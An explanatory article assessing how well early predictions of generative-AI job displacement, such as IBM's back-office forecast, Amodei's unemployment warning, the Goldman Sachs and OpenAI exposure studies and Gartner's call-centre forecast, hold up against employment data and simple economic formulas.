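# How well early generative AI job displacement predictions have held up

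## What was predicted and how a jobs forecast can be scored

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images in response to requests in ordinary language. Most people first encountered it in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Over the next two and a half years, banks, research firms, AI developers and large employers predicted that it would take over much office work, including work in customer support, law and consulting. Some feared the displacement this would cause, while others advertised it. Displacement is a fall in the number of people employed in a kind of work because AI does part of it. It can happen without layoffs if a firm shrinks by attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. The people who lose out are then those the firm would otherwise have hired.

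The predictions run from August 2022, slightly before ChatGPT, when the research firm Gartner published a forecast about call centres, to the middle of 2025. It is too early to score later claims, which have had about eighteen months at most to come true. Before job losses appear in the data, firms have to buy the software, reorganise work around it and employ fewer people, and statisticians have to count the change. Brookings, the Washington think tank, judged in a review of the research that any lasting effect of today's large language models (the systems behind chatbots) would probably take years to appear in employment data. Some of the older claims are not due yet either, including two of the best known, by the chief executives of IBM and Anthropic.

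### Four kinds of claim

Much of the confusion about whether the predictions came true comes from people reporting four kinds of statement as though they were one.

An exposure estimate gives the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs and researchers at OpenAI produced widely cited early estimates. Exposure alone does not measure job losses, since an employer may never use the software, or may use it and keep everyone. Adoption is the actual use of AI by firms or workers, and it can differ a good deal from exposure. Brookings points to several clerical and office-administration occupations that rank high on exposure and low on current use. Exposure rankings also differ from one another. Some rest on human judgement and others on ratings generated by a language model.

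Forecasts that give a number and a date, such as Gartner's, are the easiest to check, provided somebody counts the thing being forecast. A forecast of lower labour costs, for instance, isn't a forecast of fewer jobs, because the savings can come from shorter calls or lower wages.

Companies also made statements about their own staff, as the Swedish payments firm Klarna did about its customer-service assistant. A company knows its own payroll better than outsiders do, but it also wants to impress investors. Brookings warns that executives who are constantly asked about AI have an incentive to credit it with decisions they would have made anyway, and that a chief executive looks better blaming AI for a hiring freeze than admitting to over-hiring after the pandemic.

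Executives' warnings are the loosest kind. The speaker wants people to prepare, and says what could happen.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) put several kinds of claim about AI and jobs side by side. It reported a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could cause mass unemployment. It quoted Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta would "probably" have an AI in 2025 that could write code like a mid-level engineer. It also listed recent layoffs, including 6,000 at Microsoft and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike, which mentioned AI in explaining its cut. Only Amodei's warning gave a figure for national employment. Zuckerberg's prediction was about what the software could do, and it could have been entirely right without any engineer losing a job, though he did expect less need for human coders eventually. The layoffs had already happened, whatever their causes. Chicago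 Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* makes a related criticism of job-loss forecasts in general, that they "move quickly from technical capability to labor-market outcome".

### What a claim needs before anyone can score it

One hypothetical forecast is that by May 2028 generative AI will have cut US employment of customer service representatives by 20%. It has a quantity (the number of people employed), a population (one occupation in one country) and a resolution date, when someone can judge it right or wrong. It also implies a counterfactual, which is what employment would have been without generative AI.

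The quantity in a jobs forecast is often ambiguous. "Jobs replaced" can mean jobs that ceased to exist, or the net change after the firm has hired other people with the money it saved, and a firm can cut jobs in the first sense while its total employment grows. The population is a problem when the group has no agreed definition, as with "white-collar" work, or when jobs move abroad, because a national count records the loss but not the reason. A forecast for "the coming years" sets no date by which it can be judged wrong.

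The hard part of scoring a jobs forecast is estimating the counterfactual, because nobody can observe what employment would have been without AI. Suppose an occupation was already shrinking by 3% a year before ChatGPT. After three years it would have been about 9% smaller even without AI. If it actually shrank by 12%, AI accounts for about 3 points of the fall, and attributing all 12 to AI overstates its effect by a factor of four. Raw employment figures can also understate the effect. An occupation that had been growing by 3% a year and then stayed flat for three years is about 8% below its earlier trend, even if no employer announced layoffs.

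Extending an old trend is only a first step, because other things changed at the same time. Brookings lists pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work, exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as ways in which AI-exposed occupations may differ from the rest. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, whose work Brookings reviews, found that job advertisements fell further in AI-exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before the public could use ChatGPT. They think the rise in interest rates fits the timing better. A forecaster who attributed the whole change between early 2022 and 2025 to AI would therefore include months before ChatGPT was released.

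### IBM's 7,800 back-office roles

In May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that IBM would suspend or slow hiring in back-office functions such as human resources. According to *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work* (Ford, 2023), IBM had roughly 26,000 people in roles that did not deal with customers, and Krishna "could easily see" AI and automation replacing 30% of them over five years. Bloomberg multiplied those two numbers to get the well-known figure of 7,800. IBM's spokesperson said that part of any reduction would come from not filling vacancies, and another statement, quoted in CRN's *IBM Explores AI, Automation To Replace Thousands Of Jobs*, denied that there was a "blanket" hiring pause.

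Krishna qualified the claim that August, saying he had been "slightly misquoted." Confino (2023) reported in *IBM CEO who plans hiring pause for 7,800 jobs due to A.I* that IBM would not eliminate the roles, but would leave unfilled those that came open through normal attrition of 5% to 6% a year for five years. If nobody replaced the people who left, a group of 26,000 would shrink by about 5,900 over five years at 5% attrition and by about 6,900 at 6%. Not hiring would therefore get IBM most of the way to 7,800, however well the software works. Whether AI deserves credit for the reduction depends on whether IBM could have run its back office without those people if it had not had AI, and no published figures show whether it could have.

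The IBM claim does moderately well against the four requirements. It has a quantity and a population, and its resolution date is May 2028 if the five years run from the interview. But IBM doesn't publish a back-office headcount, so an outsider may be no better able to score the forecast in 2028 than now.

IBM's disclosures are incomplete. In May 2025 Krishna told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI had taken over the work of several hundred human resources staff. *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* (Shibu, 2025) added that an internal agent called AskHR now handled 94% of routine HR tasks. Two years of the five-year forecast had passed by then, and an even pace towards 7,800 would have meant about 3,100 roles. Several hundred is far short of that, though human resources is only one back-office function. The number replaced since the forecast may be even lower.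 In April 2023, before the forecast, Krishna had written that 50 HR workers using AI could do what had previously taken 700, and that this had freed people for other HR services. SHRM, the association for human resources professionals, notes that IBM did not say when the reductions it announced later had happened. If the two statements describe the same jobs, some of the replacement took place before the forecast began.

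Krishna also said in 2025 that AI had increased IBM's total employment, because savings in some areas paid for programmers and salespeople in others. That is hard to reconcile with IBM's *Data and Policies*, which reports 282,200 employees at IBM and its wholly owned subsidiaries for 2023, 270,300 for 2024 and 264,300 for 2025, a fall of about 6% in two years. Bloomberg's 2023 article gave "about 260,000", but that looks like a different or looser count, so comparing it with the 2024 figure probably wouldn't show a real rise. The fall in IBM's own figures doesn't prove that AI displaced workers, because the table doesn't break down employment by function or explain the changes.

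In February 2026 IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced that the company would triple entry-level hiring that year. IBM said on its own site that this meant US hiring. In Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026), LaMoreaux said that AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier and that IBM had to rewrite every one. A junior developer who once spent 34 hours a week coding now works on marketing, visits clients or builds new products. The plan counts against reading the 2023 forecast as a sign that IBM would stop hiring. It is not clearly a retreat from that forecast, because the forecast concerned back-office roles, the plan covers developers among others, and the reports give no starting number for the tripling. IBM had also cut about 1% of its staff the year before, according to Axios, which quoted the company's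 reason as "business demand". Total headcount fell by about 2% that year, so layoffs on that scale explain only part of the decline. Unfilled vacancies could explain the rest, which would fit Krishna's description of the policy, and so could the sale of a business.

### Amodei's warning

The most widely repeated sentence from the Axios interview of 28 May 2025 is the journalists' paraphrase that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in the next one to five years. Retellings have already lost some of its detail. Chicago Booth Review, for example, gives the period as "within five years", which leaves out the one-year lower end of the range.

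"Entry-level white-collar job" has no official definition, unlike the unemployment rate, which is the number of people without work who are looking for it divided by the number who are either working or looking. IBM's definition includes recent graduates, people returning to the workforce and people changing careers. Researchers using government data usually have to use age instead, which leaves out a 45-year-old career changer.

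The warning makes two separate forecasts, one that half of entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear and one that unemployment will reach 10% to 20%. For unemployment to rise from 4% to 10%, another 6 in every 100 members of the labour force must be out of work and looking. If they all come from the lost entry-level white-collar jobs, those jobs must make up at least 12% of the labour force, and nobody displaced can find other work, retire or go back to college. For 20% unemployment, the share must be at least 32%. Either the warning includes losses well beyond entry-level office jobs, or the unemployment forecast is much harder to meet than the jobs forecast. Half of the entry-level jobs could disappear while unemployment stayed below 10%. Axios also quotes Amodei describing a "very possible scenario" in which cancer is cured, the economy grows rapidly and "20% of people don't have jobs".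 That is different from 20% unemployment, because people without jobs include retired people and students who aren't looking for work.

Read literally, the forecast period runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so it has begun but has more than three years left. Even when it ends, the forecast will be hard to call wrong, because Amodei said "could" and gave no probability. In the meantime, it can be checked against US unemployment, which was 4.0% in November 2026, close to its level when Amodei spoke. In July, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Amodei repeated the warning in January and had changed its framing by May.

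How much an unemployment rate of 4.0% should change a person's forecast depends on how they expected the rise to happen. Suppose that in May 2025 someone saw a 50% chance of unemployment reaching 10% between May 2026 and May 2030, and thought it equally likely to happen at any point in those four years. By November 2026 an eighth of that period had passed without it, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, lowers the 50% to about 47%. The revision should be larger for someone who expected a steady climb, because some of the climb would be visible by now. It should be smaller for someone who holds the view Axios set out, in which business leaders see the savings "almost overnight" and the change comes gradually and then suddenly. There is still enough time for such a rise, since US unemployment went from 5% to 10% in under two years during the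 Great Recession.

The unemployment rate can also stay flat or fall because people stop looking for work, since they are then no longer counted as unemployed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell by a tenth of a point that month because people left the labour market. The workforce shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. If 4 in 100 people in the workforce are unemployed and one of them stops looking, the rate falls to 3 in 99, or about 3%, though nobody has found a job. The US labour force is roughly 170 million, so counting the whole missing million as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6%, far below 10%. A better early test is whether firms stop opening new jobs and refilling old ones, which Axios described as the first step. That would affect the hiring of young people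 well before it affected the national rate.

### The employment data

No source of employment data records why a job disappeared or never opened. The sources also differ in how finely they divide the workforce and how quickly they show changes, and these differences alone can make a forecast look right in one source and wrong in another.

The most detailed public count of jobs by occupation comes from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics programme (OEWS), an employer survey run by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). To get reliable numbers for hundreds of occupations, BLS combines answers from six half-yearly rounds over three years. Estimates for May 2025 therefore draw partly on answers from November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. If an occupation lost 12% of its jobs overnight, a simple average of six rounds would show a 4% loss after one year, 8% after two and the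 full 12% only after three. BLS partly corrects for this lag by scaling the results to current employment in each industry, but the mix of occupations within an industry still comes partly from old answers. The survey also excludes self-employed workers, including freelancers, and does not collect workers' ages.

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is faster. Interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month, and the households' answers are used to calculate the unemployment rate. The survey includes the self-employed and records age, occupation and whether a person is looking for work. But its sample is too small to track narrow groups precisely from month to month. Suppose a month's sample holds 200 workers in their early twenties in some group of occupations, and 5% of them are unemployed. Because of sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, so the survey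 couldn't reliably detect a real two-point rise. Researchers can reduce this error by averaging over many months, but then they lose the speed.

The BLS payroll survey collects monthly job totals from employers by industry, so the totals don't change when a bank replaces clerks with the same number of engineers. BLS also revises its early totals. With the November 2026 report, which showed a loss of 6,000 jobs, it cut its September and October figures by a combined 78,000, as Rainey noted. Private payroll processors have more detailed data. ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms, has individual records that include specific occupations and demographics. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used these records to follow young workers in exposed occupations in more detail than the CPS allows, as Brookings describes. But ADP's data cover only its clients, who are not a random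 sample of employers, and the data are proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check.

Job advertisements change sooner than any headcount, because a firm shrinking by attrition stops advertising months before its payroll looks much smaller. But an advertisement only shows that an employer intends to hire. One listing may fill thirty posts or none, some hiring never involves a public listing, and employers cut advertising quickly when borrowing gets expensive, as the 2022 decline suggests.

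Researchers can use online career profiles, on sites such as LinkedIn, to track job titles and seniority at named companies across countries, including companies that publish no breakdown of their own staff. These profiles may be the only way for an outsider to estimate the size of IBM's back office. But people write their own profiles, for their own purposes. Consultants and lawyers are more likely to have one than call-centre workers, job titles change with fashion, and someone who loses a job in March but doesn't update their profile until September counts as employed for those six months.

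## How exposure estimates become forecasts of lost jobs

In March 2023, OpenAI and Goldman Sachs published two of the best-known estimates of how much work AI could affect. Both start from O*NET, a US government database that describes about a thousand occupations by their tasks and activities. Turning an exposure estimate into a number of lost jobs takes several more steps, which some press coverage skipped.

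### Rating the tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, counted a task as exposed if a large language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it with no loss of quality. Raters gave each task one of three labels. E1, or direct exposure, means that ChatGPT or a similar OpenAI interface would be enough to halve the time. E2 means that the model alone would not be enough, but software built on it would, such as a tool for searching a firm's own documents. E0 means that neither would. The raters were the researchers themselves, contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models, and GPT-4.

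The study has three measures of an occupation's exposure, which differ in how they count E2 tasks. α (alpha) ignores them, β (beta) counts each as half a task, and ζ (zeta) counts them in full. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which one is E1, five are E2 and four are E0, its exposure is 10% on α, 35% on β and 60% on ζ.

The famous results, which use β, are that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. The 10% threshold is low, because an occupation with ten tasks meets it if two of them would go faster with software that may not exist yet. The 19% figure depends heavily on β's half weight. On the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed ranges from 3% on α to 49% if all the extra software gets built. The later published version of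 *GPTs are GPTs* has a similar spread, from 1.8% of jobs to just over 46%.

Eloundou and colleagues wrote that they "do not make predictions about the development or adoption timeline" of large language models. Their definition of exposure also does not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one.

The individual ratings are less reliable than they look. Humans and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time on whether a task was E1. But each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time, mostly on tasks that neither had picked. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22, though it was 0.65 when E2 tasks counted in full, and the researchers found close agreement on β once they averaged over whole occupations. The human raters also mostly didn't know which occupation an activity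 belonged to, even though executing a sales transaction is a different task for a casino cashier than for an online merchant. So the scores are probably better for comparing broad groups of occupations than for measuring how much of any one job AI could do.

### From exposed tasks to 300 million jobs

Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs used a different test in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). Drawing on earlier research, they judged that generative AI could automate 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O*NET, such as processing information and scheduling work. O*NET also rates the difficulty of activities on a seven-point scale, and the economists assumed that AI could manage anything up to level 4. Completing tax forms for a small business is a 4, and ruling on a complicated motion in court is a 6. They also assumed that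 AI could not automate occupations done mainly outdoors or through physical labour.

They then calculated how much of each occupation's workload fell within those limits, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. About two-thirds of US occupations had some exposure. After weighting occupations by the number of people in them, the economists estimated that AI could automate a quarter of US work, including 46% in office and administrative support, 44% in law and 6% in construction. Their global estimate was 18%, after adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming no effect on farming in emerging economies. They expressed this as the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs exposed to automation. This total adds up parts of jobs, so four people who could each hand a quarter of their work to AI count as one exposed job, and all four may stay employed.

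The figure of 300 million jobs is hard to reproduce. If it is 18% of all jobs, the total is about 1.7 billion, but more than 3 billion people work worldwide. Perhaps the economists left out some countries or adjusted for part-time work, but they don't explain the conversion in the text.

They also varied how capable they assumed AI would be. Assuming much weaker AI cut the exposed share of US work from 25% to 14%, but assuming much stronger AI raised it only to 27%. Because the estimate counts only 13 work activities as exposed, the large improvements in AI since 2023 hardly change it unless AI also takes on activities that were not on the list. Adding robots that could do physical work raised the exposed share to 35%.

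Hatzius and colleagues expected AI to replace a much smaller share of jobs. They assumed "for illustration" that AI would probably replace a worker if at least 50% of the job's tasks were exposed, and would assist the worker if the share was 10% to 49%. That put 7% of US employment in the first group, 63% in the second and 30% in neither. Seven per cent is roughly 11 million jobs, but the number depends on the 50% cut-off. The cut-off could make the estimate too low, because a firm with a hundred workers whose jobs are 49% exposed might well manage with fewer, or too high, because half the tasks in a job that is 50% exposed may still need a person. If the US ratio of replaced jobs to exposed work applied everywhere, 300 million exposed jobs would mean about 84 million replaced. That figure doesn't subtract displaced workers who find new jobs, and Hatzius and colleagues assumed that most would,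 in jobs that were only slightly less productive.

Their forecast has no fixed end date because its ten-year period begins when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. They noted that electric motors and personal computers took about 20 years after the technological breakthrough to reach that level of adoption. They considered their findings too uncertain to include in their "baseline economic forecasts".

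Little of this reached people who read only the news coverage. SiliconANGLE's *Goldman Sachs report says AI could put 300 million jobs at risk* (2023) described generative AI as "automating about 300 million jobs over the next decade". Zawya's *AI may affect 300mln full time jobs* reported that the technology could "replace the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs". Both articles presented exposure as replacement, and SiliconANGLE's also added a ten-year timeframe.

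### The employment formula

To estimate what exposure does to employment, a forecaster needs two more things, the labour that AI actually saves and the amount of output that customers want:

*New employment = old employment × change in output × change in labour needed per unit of output*

The changes are ratios, so output growth of 4% is 1.04. The labour saved per unit of output is the exposed share of the work multiplied by the adoption rate and the share of time saved where people use AI.

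Suppose AI could help with 50% of an occupation's work, people use it for 40% of that work, and it cuts the time spent on those tasks by 30%. Each unit of output then needs 6% less labour (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3). If output grows by 4%, employment falls by about 2.2% (1.04 × 0.94 ≈ 0.978). Turning 50% exposure into a 50% loss of jobs requires assuming that people use AI for all the work it could help with, that this work then takes no time, and that output doesn't grow.

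| Change to the starting case | Labour per unit of output | Output | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (50% exposed, 40% adoption, 30% time saved) | −6.0% | +4% | −2.2% |
| Exposure of 15% | −1.8% | +4% | +2.1% |
| Exposure of 75% | −9.0% | +4% | −5.4% |
| Adoption of 10% | −1.5% | +4% | +2.4% |
| Adoption of 90% | −13.5% | +4% | −10.0% |
| Time saved of 10% | −2.0% | +4% | +1.9% |
| Time saved of 60% | −12.0% | +4% | −8.5% |
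| No output growth | −6.0% | 0% | −6.0% |
| Output growth of 10% | −6.0% | +10% | +3.4% |

Exposure, adoption and time saved enter the formula in the same way, so doubling any of them turns the 2.2% fall in employment into an 8.5% fall. They differ in how far each can plausibly move. Adoption can range from almost none to almost complete, and it produces the widest swing in the table. Output has the largest effect per percentage point. An extra point of output growth adds about 0.94 points to employment, while an extra point of adoption subtracts about 0.16. Output growth of 6.4% would cancel the whole labour saving in the starting case.

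The 2.2% is the fall in employment from its old level, not from the level it would have reached without AI. If output would have grown by 4% anyway, AI has lowered employment by 6% relative to that level. If output grew only because AI made the product cheaper, AI has lowered employment by just 2.2%.

Adoption in this formula means the share of exposed work that people do with AI, which is a stricter measure than the number of firms or workers using it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) also lists task reassignment as a separate stage between adoption and employment change, and staff whose tasks AI takes over may spend the time on other work.

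Time saved is easy to confuse with productivity. A worker who becomes 27% more productive needs about 21% less time for the same output, since 1 divided by 1.27 is 0.79. The gap is small here but widens as gains grow. The formula also requires the share of an occupation's hours that is exposed, but exposure scores usually give the share of its tasks, so a task that takes up half the week can count the same as one that takes ten minutes.

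The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses a more elaborate version of this calculation for its ten-year projections. According to its *Employment Projections* methods page, it first projects each industry's output, then estimates the hours of work needed based on that output, wages relative to prices, and a trend representing technological change. It converts the hours into jobs using the average working week and divides the jobs among occupations according to each industry's mix of occupations. BLS economists adjust those occupational shares when they expect a structural change, which is one point where a judgement about AI can affect the projections.

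### Extra output and new tasks

The formula takes output growth as given, but AI can change output and create new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate three effects. The displacement effect occurs when machines take over tasks that people used to do, though those people may keep their jobs. The productivity effect occurs when automation makes production cheaper, which increases demand for labour in the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines.

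How much the productivity effect helps an occupation depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose labour is the only cost, and a 6% labour saving lowers the price by 6%. If customers keep spending the same amount, they buy 6.4% more and employment doesn't change. If they respond half as strongly, employment falls by about 3%, and if they respond twice as strongly, it rises by about 6%. Labour is almost never the only cost, and firms may keep part of the saving as profit, so the real response would generally be weaker, but whether employment rises or falls can still depend on customers.

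New tasks count in the formula as extra labour per unit. If instructing the AI and checking its output takes 2% of the old hours, the net saving in the starting case is 4%, and the fall in employment shrinks from 2.2% to about 0.2%. A fairly small amount of new work can therefore offset most of the loss. Exposure scores leave this work out because O*NET lists the tasks that people already do.

Smith (2026) argues in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* that people who expect mass job loss overlook this effect. His example is software development, where engineers write less code themselves and spend more time deciding what the AI should write, checking its code and fitting it into products. He cites a chart by the economist Guy Berger in which developers' share of the US labour force is near its highest ever and rising. The chart is evidence against the expectation that AI would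 have shrunk the occupation by now. It is weaker evidence that AI creates new tasks, since the AI boom has also increased demand for software.

Historical evidence gives some support to both sides. Hatzius and colleagues cited research by David Autor and others finding that 60% of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. They also used Acemoglu and Restrepo's data to show that job creation roughly kept pace with displacement in the first decades after the Second World War but has fallen behind since the 1980s. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower employment growth in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, slower creation of new tasks, and slower productivity growth. New tasks usually appear, but they may come too late or be too few to make up for the jobs lost. For a five-year forecast, the record since the 1980s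 seems more relevant than an eighty-year average, and Hatzius and colleagues accepted that the near-term effect on demand for labour could be negative.

### How much exposed work is worth automating

A firm won't automate a task just because it can, if the software, the integration and the checking cost more than the labour. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, makes this the central step of a low estimate. The result is for total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

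- 19.9% of the economy's tasks, measured by their share of GDP, are exposed to AI. This comes from Eloundou and colleagues.
- For 23% of the exposed tasks, using AI would be profitable within ten years.
- AI saves 27% of labour costs in those tasks, an average from early experiments with call-centre workers and writers.
- Labour makes up 57% of the cost of exposed tasks.

The first two give the often-quoted figure that AI will affect only about 4.6% of tasks in ten years. All four give a gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In the employment formula, 4.6% of tasks and a 27% saving would cut labour per unit of output by roughly 1.2% in ten years, which ordinary growth in output would easily offset. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), which tabulates published forecasts, accordingly summarises Acemoglu's position as minimal disruption to employment by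 2030.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula but changed three of the inputs. They put exposure at 60%, the profitable share at 50% and the saving at 40%, and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times the earlier estimate. The change in exposure triples the result, the change in the profitable share slightly more than doubles it, and the change in the saving multiplies it by about one and a half. The total labour saving over ten years rises from 1.2% to 12%.

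Aghion and Bunel's objection to the 23% is persuasive. That number comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that interprets images, at the costs of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast of generative AI assumes that costs won't fall and that the two technologies are alike. In Svanberg's own model, the profitable share reaches around 50% after ten years if computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, and about 80% if they halve every year. The 60% for exposure is more doubtful. It comes from a study that matched AI to the abilities workers need, a much broader test than whether AI can halve the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel then multiply it by savings measured on a few tasks that suit AI very well, such as programming and writing. A broad definition of exposure should go with a lower average saving, so 0.68 probably overstates the effect of the AI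 of 2024.

AI has improved a great deal since then, however. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the estimate holds measurements from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fixed for a decade. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tries to account for this improvement with experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in the best models cut completion times by 8%. Projecting that forward gives an average productivity gain of about 175% for the decade instead of 27%. A 175% gain means that tasks take about 64% less time, not that they cost 175% less. In the starting case of the employment formula, a productivity gain of 27% would reduce employment by 0.4%, and a gain of 175% would reduce it by 9.2%. So a forecaster who got exposure and adoption right in 2023, but assumed that AI would stay as useful as it was then, could be wrong about job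 losses by a factor of more than twenty.

Some of the other things missing from Acemoglu's estimate would not eliminate jobs. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* lists better performance in work that machines already do, faster scientific progress and new tasks for people. All three would raise growth, but the first takes no tasks away from people and the last gives them more. High growth forecasts therefore don't imply high job losses. When Goldman's economists assumed that AI displaced nobody, their estimated boost to annual labour productivity growth fell only from 1.5 percentage points to 1.2.

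All of these calculations also need assumptions about timing. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adds an adoption timeline to Acemoglu's framework. Its modellers based the timeline on how comparable technologies had spread, and they caution that the data on AI's early effects are still limited.

### The official exposure categories

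In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began publishing its own exposure ratings, in four categories from low to very high. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combine five outside sources. Three are theoretical. One, by Felten, Raj and Seamans, is based on whether AI applications relate to the abilities an occupation requires. The other two, by Eloundou and colleagues and by Eisfeldt and colleagues, are based on whether a language model could halve the time an occupation's tasks take. The remaining two sources use records of what people do with AI. Anthropic matched conversations and software requests to its Claude models with O*NET tasks, and Microsoft did something similar with its Copilot assistant.

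BLS ranked every occupation within each source and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1. For each occupation, it took the median rank from the three theoretical sources and the average rank from the two observed ones. A clustering algorithm then used those two numbers to sort the 831 occupations into four groups. For the 75 occupations missing from a source, BLS estimated the missing rank from the other sources and from the occupation's broader group.

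Three of the five sources rely on the OpenAI study's rubric from early 2023, so the five are not fully independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied that rubric to the same kind of task list, using GPT-3.5 as the rater. Anthropic's measure, one of the two that are supposed to reflect real use, counts a task only if the OpenAI study rated it as one that AI could speed up. The theoretical score is the middle of three ranks, so the survey by Felten and colleagues can never move it outside the range set by the other two ranks, which both come from the rubric.

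BLS states that the categories don't forecast employment or wages, or estimate how likely firms are to adopt AI or replace workers. This is partly because of the method. The categories rank occupations relative to one another, so if AI became twice as useful in every occupation, none would change category. They also don't distinguish AI that does the work from AI that helps a person do it. The theoretical sources assume AI from mid-2023 or earlier, and the usage records probably overrepresent early adopters of particular products. Those records contain conversations but don't identify the user's occupation, so someone who asks Claude to check a contract may be a lawyer or a tenant.

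BLS itself projects job losses for some occupations and growth for others in the same exposure category. TechInformed points out that customer service representatives and web developers are both among the 206 occupations in the very high group. BLS projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035, while employment of web developers will grow by nearly 4%. Even steep falls can have causes other than generative AI. BLS projects a fall of nearly 28% for telephone operators, which it attributes to automated phone systems.

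The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes full employment in the final year of its projections, so they aren't an independent check on pessimistic forecasts. According to the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the method would show higher output and the same number of jobs. BLS has no data on how AI's effects would differ between industries, so it assumes that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past. It says the method would be unlikely to work if technology advanced much faster. It adjusts for AI in particular occupations only where the evidence is convincing. The projections can indicate which occupations are likely to gain or lose jobs relative to others, but they would show no mass unemployment in 2035 even if AI were about to cause it.

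## Customer support: the predictions and what happened

Gartner (2022) made the most precise forecast about customer support on 31 August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. It predicted that by 2026 "conversational AI", meaning chatbots and voicebots that deal with customers directly, would cut the cost of contact-centre labour worldwide by $80 billion. About 17 million people then worked as contact-centre agents. Gartner estimated that AI automated 1.6% of their interactions with customers, and expected the share to reach 10% by 2026. It expected progress to be slow at first because firms needed expensive specialists to build and maintain these systems, and it expected organisations with 2,500 or more agents to lead.

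### Gartner's $80 billion

The $80 billion in savings is hard to reconcile with the share of interactions automated. If the savings come only from the extra interactions that AI takes over, which are 8.4% of the total, and all interactions cost the same, then employers spend about $950 billion a year on agents, or $56,000 for each of the 17 million. That is far more than agents earn. An average call-centre worker in the United States earns $2,866 a month, or about $34,000 a year, and one in the Philippines earns between $243 and $1,948 a month, according to *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026). Payroll taxes and benefits don't close a gap that large, especially for a workforce that is mostly outside rich countries. Counting the full 10% of interactions, including those already automated in 2022, only lowers the figure to $47,000 per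 agent.

Partly automated calls could make up the difference. Gartner said that an AI that collects the customer's name, policy number and reason for calling could save up to a third of the time an agent would normally spend. If the average agent worldwide costs $20,000 a year, which is a rough guess, the total wage bill is $340 billion, and $80 billion is 23.5% of it. Fully automating another 8.4% of interactions would save 8.4% of the wage bill. The remaining 15% would have to come from calls that AI shortens. If AI saved a third of the agent's time on each of those calls, it would have to shorten about 45% of all interactions.

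Gartner's forecast of $80 billion in savings is internally consistent only if "one in ten" means interactions with no human involved, and AI also assists with nearly half of the total. Gartner's wording is ambiguous, because it describes conversational AI as automating "all or part" of an interaction. If the one in ten includes calls that AI only shortens, the savings are much smaller and could not reach $80 billion at any believable wage.

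At $20,000 per agent, the forecast saving equals the labour cost of 4 million agents. But Gartner was not forecasting 4 million lost jobs. It presented the technology partly as help for employers who could not find enough staff, so some of the saving would have been wages for unfilled posts.

### "Totally, totally gone"

On 22 July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation, a Deutsche Bank economist asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which areas would see job losses. Altman answered that some were "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as the example. He said that an AI could now do everything any support agent at a company could do, that it did not make mistakes, and that people who called customer support would be talking to an AI (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025).

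Altman's remark includes no number or date. Taken literally, it is mostly about who answers the phone, so it would fit a company whose AI takes every call and passes the hard ones to a person. Earlier in the same conversation, Altman said that "no one knows what happens next" and made fun of smart-sounding predictions about the economy.

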